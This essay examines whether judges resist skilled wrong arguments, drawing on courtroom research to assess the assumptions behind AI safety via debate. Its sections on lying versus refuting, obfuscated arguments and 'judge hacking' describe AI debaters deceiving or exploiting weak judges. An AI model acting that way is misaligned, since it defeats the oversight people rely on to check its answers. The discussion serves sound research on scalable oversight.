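# Do Judges Resist Skilled Wrong Arguments? Courtroom Evidence and AI Debate

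## What AI debate assumes about its judge, and why courts bear on it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate*.

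The proposal for AI debate started from the limits of ordinary training. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if the task is too hard to demonstrate, by scoring the system's attempts. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Scoring stops working when answers are too complicated for a person to tell good ones from bad ones. A second system could then point out flaws in an answer, but its criticisms may also be wrong, and somebody has to point that out too. A debate continues this exchange until a person can decide. The method is therefore meant for a weak judge, meaning one who knows less or reasons less well than the debaters.

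### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no reply, Bob wins. Each picks the line of argument most likely to win instead of listing every consideration, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board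 game Go. A beginner cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

The verdict then becomes a reward for training. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earned a reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind. One copy of a Gemini model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticises the solution, and a smaller model judges. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training changes the model in both roles but not the judge. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without a debate.

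Some researchers also use "debate" to mean a group of models discussing a question and then taking a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge, which is the only kind relevant here.

### Lying and refuting

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater who opens with a falsehood loses to any opponent good enough to find the refutation. Training a model against a copy of itself supplies such an opponent, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. The hope is that in every Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

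If the claim is false for some kind of question, training rewards the debater who lies and produces better liars. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Eight years later, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the core premise of the method, though some of their results made them doubt it.

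### The last small step

There is also a body of mathematics in favour of debate. It comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a debater may hand it a solution to check, it can decide the problems in NP, and each further exchange extends its reach. A debate of many rounds has the form

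∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has an answer, and so on, until H rules for Alice on question q. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a limited judge can settle a dispute without doing the whole calculation. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169. The judge does not count them, but Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so at least one of her figures must be wrong if they add up to 169. Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and Bob again identifies a wrong count. After about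 ten rounds, the dispute has shrunk to one number, say 713, which Alice calls prime. The judge divides 713 by 23, gets 31, and rules against her.

The outcome depends on that division. A judge inclined to think that 713 is prime would have ruled for Alice and accepted the false total, even though Bob had played perfectly.

Later theory shortens the judge's work and keeps the dependence. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have one debater write out a whole computation and the other point to a single step as wrong, so that the judge looks only there. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read 23 bits: 20 to find the place and three to check it. (They call the technique cross-examination, though it involves no witness.)

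Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with arguments that rest on many fallible pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, and her opponent Bob will find an error about a quarter of the time by checking one at random. If Alice had claimed only 50, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under their rules, Bob can win by showing that her argument is that fragile. A person still has to rule on a claim directly in the end. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory treats human judgement as a "black-box oracle", which gives answers without showing how it reaches them. They prove that, for this class of problems, no method that treats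 judgement this way can beat theirs by more than a constant factor. Further progress would need some assumption about how people judge.

Occasional random errors by a judge do little harm, because one can ask again and take the majority answer. Systematic errors are worse, even when they are rare. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that people might be wrong on only one in a hundred of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer their disputes towards those questions. That would be a form of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. UK AISI's sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, lists good human input among the key assumptions that debate requires.

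### Four premises about the judge

The assumption that the judge rules correctly is too broad to test because it contains at least four premises: that the judge gives substance more weight than skill, that confidence does not mislead the judge, that the opponent's reply exposes the falsehood, and that procedure can correct the judge's errors.

Irving and colleagues hope that skill at convincing the judge will come to mean "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship". The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so they have similar ability, but a liar can choose whichever falsehood is easiest to defend, while an honest debater has to defend the truth even when it is awkward to explain. Irving and colleagues also describe a mistake the judge is likely to make. Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the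 weaker one was misleading. Under the rules that should be enough for Alice to win, but the judge may still believe Bob's emotional point.

Confidence matters because many questions depend on several weak pieces of evidence rather than a decisive one. For such questions, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how sure they are of each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. This works if the judge penalizes overstatement, but not if the judge takes confidence as a sign of knowledge and rewards it.

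A reply exposes a falsehood only if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge recognizes it. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater may produce an argument whose error the opponent cannot locate with any feasible amount of computation, which is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Newer protocols avoid it for some classes of question. The judge may also fail to recognize a flaw that the opponent has found. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They also imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, where the judge does not know what most of the words mean. The debaters would have to narrow the dispute to an inference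 that the judge could check by its form alone, and it is an open question whether people are good at this.

If any of the other three premises fails, procedure has to make up for it. A safeguard here means a rule of procedure meant to protect the verdict from misleading evidence or argument. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested trying several measures of this general kind: a majority vote of several judges, more weight for judges who have proved reliable, better instructions, training, and refusing questions that people are known to judge badly. They were not very worried about questions that end in an honest admission of ignorance, but they thought successful lies could be disastrous.

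### The call to test human judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked for experiments on the judges themselves. Language models of the time could not sustain a debate, so they proposed using two human debaters, one of them arguing for a falsehood, and a human judge. Each experiment would test whether the *winning* strategy was honest. An average result would not be enough, because most people are unpractised liars, and we would learn little about a trained AI system if the honest side won for that reason.

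Their other conditions follow from the same concern. The experimenter, but not the judge, must know the true answer. The false answer has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the liar's voice or hesitations should not give them away. They also wanted to know whether good judges can be identified in advance, whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another, and whether training or teamwork improves it.

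Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. Debaters would help a judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out, but they would give a judge who is attached to the bias better arguments for it. That suggests a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They called the threshold an intuition and did not claim to know whether people are above it.

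Their own attempts were informal. In a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two anecdotes settle nothing, but the first is a clear example of a sound refutation failing to persuade a judge who has misunderstood the question. Seven years later, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, still described the human judgements behind AI training as "strikingly under-examined".

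Experiments in which language models debate have given mixed results. These experiments need a comparison, since a judge might do well simply because a capable AI explained the subject. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the consultant argues for an assigned answer, the judge asks questions, and the consultant replies and then adds its last evidence. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent is the likely reason. Carro and colleagues liken consultancy to ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates one system's output and nobody contradicts it. Experimenters often also test judges with no help, since debate can beat consultancy and still leave judges no better off than they would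 be on their own.

### What a trial offers

Irving and Askell foresaw that finding people who can argue a false case well would be an obstacle. They noted that most experts have practice only in telling the truth, with law among the possible exceptions. Irving and colleagues had already written in the 2018 proposal that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates.

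In an adversarial trial, two advocates each present one party's case as favourably as the rules allow. They call witnesses, who report what they saw or, if they are experts, what they conclude, and each advocate questions the other side's witnesses. The fact-finder, a jury or a professional judge, decides what happened. If there is a jury, the judge rules on questions of law. Rules of evidence limit what the fact-finder may hear. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* summarises the United States federal rules, under which relevant evidence is admissible unless an exception applies, and many of the exceptions exist because fact-finders are fallible. For instance, a court may exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The essay suggests that AI debate could borrow such rules.

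Trials probably provide the largest record of people judging between skilled opponents on questions of fact. Courts have put such questions to laypeople for centuries, with liberty or large sums at stake. Parliaments and election campaigns also have skilled opponents, but they place fewer limits on argument and are less directed at finding the truth. Judges of debating contests score the performance. Researchers can also restage legal disputes easily, by giving a written or filmed case to mock jurors (research participants asked for a verdict) and changing one thing at a time, such as the lawyer's skill or the witness's confidence.

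Courts and AI debate differ in several ways. An advocate takes the client's side, while debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their own answers and may even agree. One refuted point can decide an AI debate, whereas a fact-finder in court weighs the whole case. An AI debater also learns from many verdicts by the same judge, and may eventually outmatch that judge by far more than any lawyer outmatches a juror.

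## How to measure whether a judge resists a skilled wrong argument

To count how often skilled wrong arguments succeed, a researcher has to know which arguments were wrong. In most trials nobody finds out, because a verdict about a past event has no later outcome to check it against. Some judicial decisions, such as pretrial release, are easier to score because the defendant later either turns up in court or doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* that such outcomes give researchers a fairly clear benchmark.

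*Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors* (Hicks, 2017) gives the example of Ronald Cotton, who was tried in the 1980s for the rape of Jennifer Thompson. Thompson was a compelling witness who seemed to have had plenty of time to look at her attacker, and the jury convicted Cotton. DNA evidence later proved him innocent, but anyone compiling statistics before then would have recorded both the identification and the verdict as correct.

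"Correct" also has two meanings, which Spencer (2006) distinguishes in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*. In the procedural sense, a verdict is correct if it applies the legal standard properly to the evidence, so a jury should acquit a guilty person when the evidence is weak. In the omniscient sense, it is correct if it matches what a rational observer with perfect information would decide. AI debate needs judges who are correct in the omniscient sense, because its purpose is to find the true answer.

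### Agreement between judge and jury

The best-known way around the problem is to ask a second person to judge the same case. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard. In a sample of 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s, judge and jury agreed 78% of the time. In 19% of the trials the jury was more lenient, acquitting when the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the reverse happened.

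Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, 2005) partially repeated the work with about 300 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Judges and juries agreed in 75% of the trials, ranging from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. The disagreements mostly went the same way as in the earlier study, 19% to 6%.

A fair amount of this agreement would arise by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. Spencer calculates that they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Excluding hung juries, the actual agreement rates are 80% in the older data and 77% in the newer.

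Spencer then works from agreement to accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 77% fits either p = 0.87 or p = 0.13, because two deciders who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as two who are nearly always right. Spencer reasonably takes the higher value, which gives an accuracy of 87% for the newer trials and 89% for the older ones.

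Spencer presents these as optimistic estimates, mainly because judge and jury heard the same lawyers and witnesses, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose persuasive falsehoods mislead both judge and jury in 20 of 100 trials, and both get the other 80 right. They agree in all 100, so the formula puts their accuracy at 100% when it is really 80%. In Spencer's calculations for the newer trials, if shared influences add about 14 percentage points to the agreement rate, the estimate of jury accuracy falls from 87% to 76%.

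This is a serious weakness here, because a skilled wrong argument could mislead both deciders. Kalven and Zeisel listed unequal lawyers among the minor causes of disagreement between judge and jury. We can learn little from that about how much lawyers matter, because a lawyer who swayed both judge and jury would have caused no disagreement.

Disagreement doesn't measure error either, because the judges' verdicts were hypothetical and some disagreements were about values. The encyclopedia article *Jury* reports that Kalven and Zeisel traced 34% of disagreements to the facts alone, 21% to values alone and 45% to a mixture. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes Kalven and Zeisel's explanation that when the evidence is close, jurors feel free to act on values that the law does not recognize. A jury that acquits because it dislikes the law may still have understood the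 facts.

Still, the agreement studies offer some evidence about lay judgement. If jurors got lost in difficult evidence, they should disagree with the judge more often as cases become more complex. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of cases where the judge rated the evidence as simple and 81% where the judge rated it as moderately complex. They agreed in only seven of the 13 cases rated as highly complex, which are the most like those a weak judge would face, but 13 cases are too few to draw a conclusion from. How close the evidence was mattered much more than its complexity. Spencer cites a reanalysis of some of the older trials in which judge and jury agreed 91% of the time when the judge thought the evidence clear, and 59% of the time when the judge thought it close. An advocate's skill can probably make the most difference in close cases.

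### What other methods can measure

Where courts or public defenders' offices assign lawyers to defendants at random, researchers can measure a lawyer's effect on verdicts without knowing who was guilty. Random assignment makes the lawyers' caseloads similar on average, so a lasting difference in verdicts must come from the lawyers. But a lawyer who wins more acquittals may be freeing innocent people, guilty people or both, and we cannot tell which from the verdicts alone.

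Exonerations reveal the truth about a case, but only years later. Hicks cites a count of 873 exonerations in the United States between 1989 and early 2012. These included 203 rape cases and 47 robberies, and mistaken eyewitnesses figured in about 80% of the rape and robbery cases. American courts convict far more people of robbery than of rape, so the list is not a fair sample of wrongful convictions. DNA can often settle who committed a rape but seldom who committed a robbery, which probably explains much of the imbalance. No matching list exists of guilty people whom juries acquitted, or of trials in which a misleading witness failed to convince the jury. Exonerations can therefore show how particular juries went wrong, but not how often juries go wrong.

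In a mock trial, the researcher can change the quality of the evidence and see whether verdicts change with it. Hicks describes two versions of a robbery. In one, a witness with normal eyesight sees the robber close up in daylight and picks out the suspect the next day. In the other, a short-sighted witness sees the robber from farther away, at night, and picks out the suspect six months later. The defendant is invented, so there is no fact about guilt, but a sensible juror should be more willing to convict in the first version.

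In Hicks's own experiment, participants noticed the viewing conditions, remembered them and understood that they affected how far to trust the identification. Their verdicts did not always reflect that understanding, and how much they did depended on whether participants had watched, heard or read the testimony. Experiments like this test whether jurors use a clue that is usually reliable, but not how they respond when a clever opponent makes the clues misleading.

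Measuring whether a judge resists a skilled wrong argument requires a test of the kind Irving and Askell proposed, with a known answer and someone arguing for the wrong one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories in which the culprit is known. Two AI systems accused different suspects, and the researchers gave persuasive devices, such as jargon or extra length, sometimes to the system accusing the culprit and sometimes to the one accusing an innocent person. Other researchers have built similar experiments around rival experts who know the answer. These tests are artificial because somebody must already have settled the question and the stakes are small.

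### Truth advantage and skill effect

When the answer is known, a judge's record can be divided into two parts. The truth advantage is how much likelier the judge is to side with the true answer than with the false one when both are argued equally well. The skill effect is how far the verdict moves towards the better-argued side, whether or not that side is right. A simple model shows how they combine:

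P(true side wins) = logistic(t + s × (skill of true side − skill of false side))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers become higher probabilities. The truth advantage is t, and the skill effect is s. The model is only an illustration, and the values that follow are invented.

Suppose t is 0.8 and s is 0.6. The true side then wins 69% of the time if the debaters are equally skilled, 55% if the false side is one unit better, and 40% if the false side is two units better. The two sides are equally likely to win when the false side is better by t/s, or about 1.3 units. Beyond that, even a judge who favours the truth between equally skilled debaters does worse than a coin toss.

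The model also shows why a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret. A different judge with no truth advantage (t = 0) is also right 69% of the time if the true side happens to be 1.3 units better at arguing. Irving and Askell foresaw this problem with unpractised liars.

Researchers can tell the two judges apart by giving the better debater the true side in some debates and the false side in others. With a skill gap of one unit, the first judge is right 80% of the time when the better debater argues the true side and 55% when the better debater argues the false side. For the judge with no truth advantage, the figures are 65% and 35%. Roughly, the average of a judge's two results reflects the truth advantage, and the difference between them reflects the skill effect.

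Liu and colleagues switched the persuasive devices between the sides in this way and found that verdicts shifted towards whichever side used them. They fitted an equation of the same logistic form, but its constant term measures how often people chose the side that spoke first. That side accused the real culprit in only two of the four stories, so the constant term does not estimate truth advantage.

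Accuracy alone is also unreliable because a judge can score well by believing whatever an AI says. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe such a judge in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. When they let a capable model choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score above 90% without resisting any argument.

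Their alternative measure is the score an AI gets for arguing for the truth minus the score it gets for arguing for a falsehood. If a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to a truthful AI's answer and 0.6 to a lying AI's answer, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For the credulous judge, the difference is zero. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the measure becomes log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability the judge gives to the true answer. At p = 0.69, this is 0.8, the same as t in the illustration.

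Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. It requires questions with known answers, and a judge who does well on those may do worse on others. It also assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves much as a deceptive model would. Any attempt to estimate t and s also has to measure skill separately from the verdicts under study, because if the skilled debater is simply the one who wins, skilled debaters win by definition. The value of t may also vary between questions, and it may be negative where the truth sounds less plausible than the lie.

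### Sensitivity and scepticism

Testing a safeguard requires separating its effect on guilty defendants from its effect on innocent ones. Suppose that jurors convict 70% of guilty defendants and 50% of innocent ones. With equal numbers of each, they are right 60% of the time. A court then warns them that eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and they convict fewer people. Whether the warning helped depends on how many of the additional acquittals went to innocent defendants and how many to guilty ones.

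| | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Correct verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Warning that adds scepticism | 55% | 35% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Warning that adds sensitivity | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 |

Scepticism means believing all evidence less, whether it is strong or weak. In the second row, it leads jurors to acquit some innocent people and an equal number of guilty people they would otherwise have convicted. Sensitivity is the ability to respond differently to strong and weak evidence. In the third row, jurors convict fewer innocent people and no fewer guilty ones.

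The last column shows d′, a standard measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how people tell a signal from noise. As Hicks explains, one calculates d′ by converting each conviction rate into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations, and subtracting the position for the innocent from the position for the guilty. More scepticism moves the threshold for conviction but leaves d′ almost unchanged, whereas a better ability to tell the guilty from the innocent raises d′.

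Judges and juries seem to differ partly in how much proof they require to convict. On Spencer's more detailed estimates for the newer trials, judges would have convicted 98% of guilty defendants and 37% of innocent ones, while juries convicted 86% and 25%. The juries' rates are 12 percentage points lower for both groups, which suggests that the difference comes more from juries requiring stronger proof than from their being better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones. Eisenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing verdicts with ratings of the evidence. Spencer's estimates are rough, and they again assume that misleading evidence did not lead judge and jury to make the same mistakes.

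They also show that scepticism can change accuracy when the numbers of guilty and innocent defendants are unequal. Spencer estimates that about 72% of the defendants were guilty, so the juries' extra caution prevented more correct convictions than wrongful ones, and their estimated accuracy is 83%, against 88% for the judges. If most of the defendants had been innocent, the same caution would have raised accuracy without making the jurors any better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

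An experiment therefore has to include both good and bad evidence. Otherwise, a warning that makes jurors doubt good and poor eyewitnesses equally could look like a success, because it lowers convictions in the cases with poor ones. Such general scepticism is even less useful in AI debate, because a judge who has to pick one of two answers has no equivalent of an acquittal. If a warning makes the judge doubt both debaters equally, the judge may feel less confident but should still pick the same winner.

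### What mock trials leave out

Much of the evidence on witnesses and safeguards comes from mock jurors, whose experience differs greatly from that of real jurors. They usually finish within a couple of hours, whereas a real trial may last for weeks and ends with the jurors deliberating together. Mock jurors also know that their decisions won't send anyone to prison. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court criticised a set of jury simulations partly because the participants were not "actual jurors sworn under oath".

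It is unclear whether people judge a case differently when their verdict has real consequences. *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) found only five studies that tested this directly, most of them from the 1970s, and their results conflict. In the most realistic one, Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel placed two extra juries in the courtroom at each of ten criminal trials in Illinois. The extra juries knew their verdicts would not count, and they tended to convict more often than the real ones. In another, students judged a fellow student accused of stealing an exam, and those who believed the hearing was real convicted *more* often and remembered more of the evidence. The other three studies found no overall difference, though in two of them the stakes mattered in combination with other conditions. In one of those two, students who thought the case was real convicted more often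 only when the evidence was weak and they controlled the punishment.

Deliberation is the other large gap. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* (Ross, 2024) describes a British dispute that shows why this gap can matter. Surveys of real jurors after trials found that hardly any believed common myths about rape, while a review of mock-jury research found overwhelming evidence that jurors do believe them. Of the review's 28 studies on whether such beliefs make people reluctant to convict, 25 found a link, but only two of the 28 included any deliberation. In the other 26, deliberation might have weakened or strengthened the jurors' belief in the myths. Another objection to mock-jury research is that mock jurors are volunteers, while 87% of real jurors in one survey would have preferred not to serve.

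Defenders of the method reply that an unrealistic experiment can still give the right comparison. If the only difference is that mock jurors convict more often than real ones, a researcher can still learn whether cross-examination lowers the conviction rate. Bornstein and McCabe explain that the problem is harder when a feature missing from the experiment changes the size of the effect, for example if an expert's warning sways mock jurors, who have nothing at stake, but not real jurors.

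Some differences between mock and real trials are easier to study. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, reviewed studies that compared students with other adults, or written trials with filmed ones, and these choices seemed to have little effect on the results. Hicks's later analysis of eyewitness experiments partly conflicts with this, as it suggests that jurors are more sensitive to the quality of testimony when they read it than when they watch it. If so, written mock trials may overstate how well real jurors judge testimony, but they may be a better guide to AI debate, which usually takes place in text.

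How much realism a study needs also depends on its purpose. *Jury Simulation Goals* (2014) recommends tight experimental control for developing theory, and realism for describing real juries or persuading policymakers to change the rules. Research on AI debate needs theory more than a description of real juries. Its judges are likely to be paid raters or AI models who each read a transcript alone and whose verdicts don't affect anyone's liberty, so in those respects they resemble mock jurors more than real ones. They would resemble mock jurors less if their verdicts were meant to control a powerful system, because they would then carry real responsibility.

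Ross proposes sending mock juries to real trials, where they would hear the evidence, deliberate in private and let researchers record them. Researchers in Oxford did this at thirty trials half a century ago, and others have since done it in Illinois and South Korea. The mock jurors would deliberate after a full-length trial with real witnesses, though they would still have no power to convict. Researchers still wouldn't know the correct verdict, so they could learn how a skilled argument affects a group of jurors but not whether the argument was wrong.

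## Whether a better lawyer changes the verdict

AI debate relies on judges giving substance more weight than an advocate's skill. Defendants with similar cases often get very different lawyers, so court records can show how much the lawyer matters. Clients who pay extra for a famous lawyer evidently think the choice matters a lot, but some judges disagree. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) quotes a federal judge who credits correct verdicts to the facts, not the lawyers.

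Win rates can't show whether a better lawyer changes the verdict, because successful lawyers can turn away weak cases and defendants with money can choose successful lawyers. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) points out that a less effective lawyer may have the better record after picking the clients with the best chances. Earlier researchers tried to correct for such differences statistically and reached conflicting results, but randomly assigning lawyers to cases avoids the problem.

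### Murder cases in Philadelphia

About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia cannot afford a lawyer, so the county pays for one. Since April 1993, a court clerk has kept a log of these defendants and sent every fifth one to the Defender Association, a nonprofit of salaried public defenders. Judges appoint private lawyers for the other four. The kind of lawyer a defendant gets therefore depends on the order of arrival, not the strength of the case. Anderson and Heaton compared the two groups on 29 characteristics, including age, neighbourhood and criminal record, and found no more differences than chance would explain.

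The sample has 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005, including 480 sent to the public defenders. Many defendants changed lawyers. Some hired their own, and the Association had to give up others because of conflicts of interest, for instance if it had once defended a witness in the case. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59% of those sent to the public defenders still had a public defender, and 16% of the other defendants had switched to one.

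Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the selection problem. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared them by their original assignment and then scaled up the difference, a method economists call instrumental variables. For example, 26.2% of the defendants assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, against 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44 defendants in every 100. Those 44 must account for the whole gap, so having a public defender reduced their chance of a life sentence by 6.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 15 percentage points. Adjusting for the defendants' records and charges brings the estimate to 16 points.

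| Outcome | Defendants sent to appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% cut) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (a 62% cut) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years less (a 24% cut) |
| Convicted of any charge | 80.1% | no clear difference |
| Number of charges proved | 2.36 | no clear difference |
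| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher (a 76% rise) |

The murder-conviction result matters most here, but it is also the weakest. Without the adjustments, the estimate is only 5 points, which could easily be chance. With them, it is statistically significant, but not after Anderson and Heaton correct for the number of outcomes they tested. The effect on life sentences is much more secure. It remains significant after that correction, and it also appears when they compare defendants in the same case who had different kinds of lawyer.

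Public defenders' clients were about as likely as the other defendants to be found guilty of at least one charge, and they were convicted on about as many charges. The benefit seems to have come mainly from convictions for less serious offences and from shorter sentences. There is also some evidence that public defenders' clients were more often acquitted of every charge. In 89 cases with two defendants, one with each kind of lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of every charge, compared with 16 of their co-defendants. However, this comparison is based on the lawyers the defendants actually had, which did not depend only on random assignment.

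The statistical approach common in earlier research would have missed much of this effect. When Anderson and Heaton applied it to the same defendants, they found no effect on murder convictions and an effect on life sentences less than a third as large.

### What the public defenders did differently

To explain the results, Anderson and Heaton interviewed thirteen lawyers who took appointments, four current or recent public defenders and three judges. (Anderson had worked in another unit of the Defender Association until 2004.)

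Pay was one explanation. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparing a murder case, $1,333 if it ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. After the first half-day, each full day in court paid another $400. Lawyers therefore earned more by going to trial but not by preparing longer. Federal death-penalty cases that go to trial take an average of 1,889 hours of lawyers' time. Anderson and Heaton calculate that two appointed lawyers who put in similar hours in Philadelphia would have made just over $2 an hour.

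Appointed lawyers also faced a conflict of interest. They depended on judges for future work, and those judges had crowded schedules and a court budget that paid for the defence. Several interviewees thought this discouraged lawyers from filing motions or asking for experts, though at least one appointed lawyer denied it. Public defenders had salaries and their own funds for experts.

Most appointed lawyers worked alone. One of them described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer comes to believe the defence is much stronger than it is. Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and with specialists who looked into the client's life for reasons to give a lighter sentence. A colleague could tell them that their theory of the case was weak.

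Anderson and Heaton conclude that the appointed lawyers generally prepared less. They found the same failing in forty death-penalty cases where courts had ruled an appointed lawyer's work ineffective. In one, the lawyer never met the client before the trial and could remember only one phone call, of less than half an hour.

Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were at least as skilled in the courtroom as the public defenders. If that is right, the difference in outcomes came from work done before trial and had little to do with eloquence.

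### Evidence from other courts

The public defender's office for Las Vegas adopted random assignment of lawyers as one of several reforms after a former client, Roberto Miranda, sued. Miranda had been sentenced to death after an inexperienced lawyer from the office represented him, and the Nevada Supreme Court later overturned his conviction because of the poor defence. The office now decides which lawyer will cover each hearing date before anyone knows which cases will be heard that day.

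Abrams and Yoon studied 76 of the office's lawyers and 11,866 felony cases opened between 2003 and 2005. Overall, 39% of the clients were sent to jail or prison. The rate was 14 points lower for lawyers near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) than for those near the bottom (the 10th). Some of this must be luck. The lawyers had about 156 cases each, and by a rough calculation, equally good lawyers with that many cases would differ by about 10 points between the same percentiles. Abrams and Yoon's statistical test rules out luck as the whole explanation, but the real spread in ability is probably smaller than 14 points. (For sentence length, their article gives two conflicting figures for the same comparison, 1.2 months and 5.8 months.)

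Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, deal with luck more directly. They studied 180 private lawyers whom a Texas county appointed in rotation to people accused of misdemeanours (less serious crimes). They rated each lawyer by how often prosecutors or courts dismissed the charges, using only cases from other months so that the measure of skill was separate from the outcome it was meant to explain. They also adjusted the ratings of lawyers with few cases towards the average. They estimate that a lawyer at the 90th percentile raises the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points compared with one at the 10th. Overall, 53% of charges end in dismissal.

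Credentials are a poor substitute for such a measure. In Las Vegas, lawyers with ten more years in the office obtained sentences about 17% shorter, but law school ranking made no clear difference. In Texas, the more effective lawyers had slightly less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Experience, race and schooling together explained only about 8% of the variation between lawyers there.

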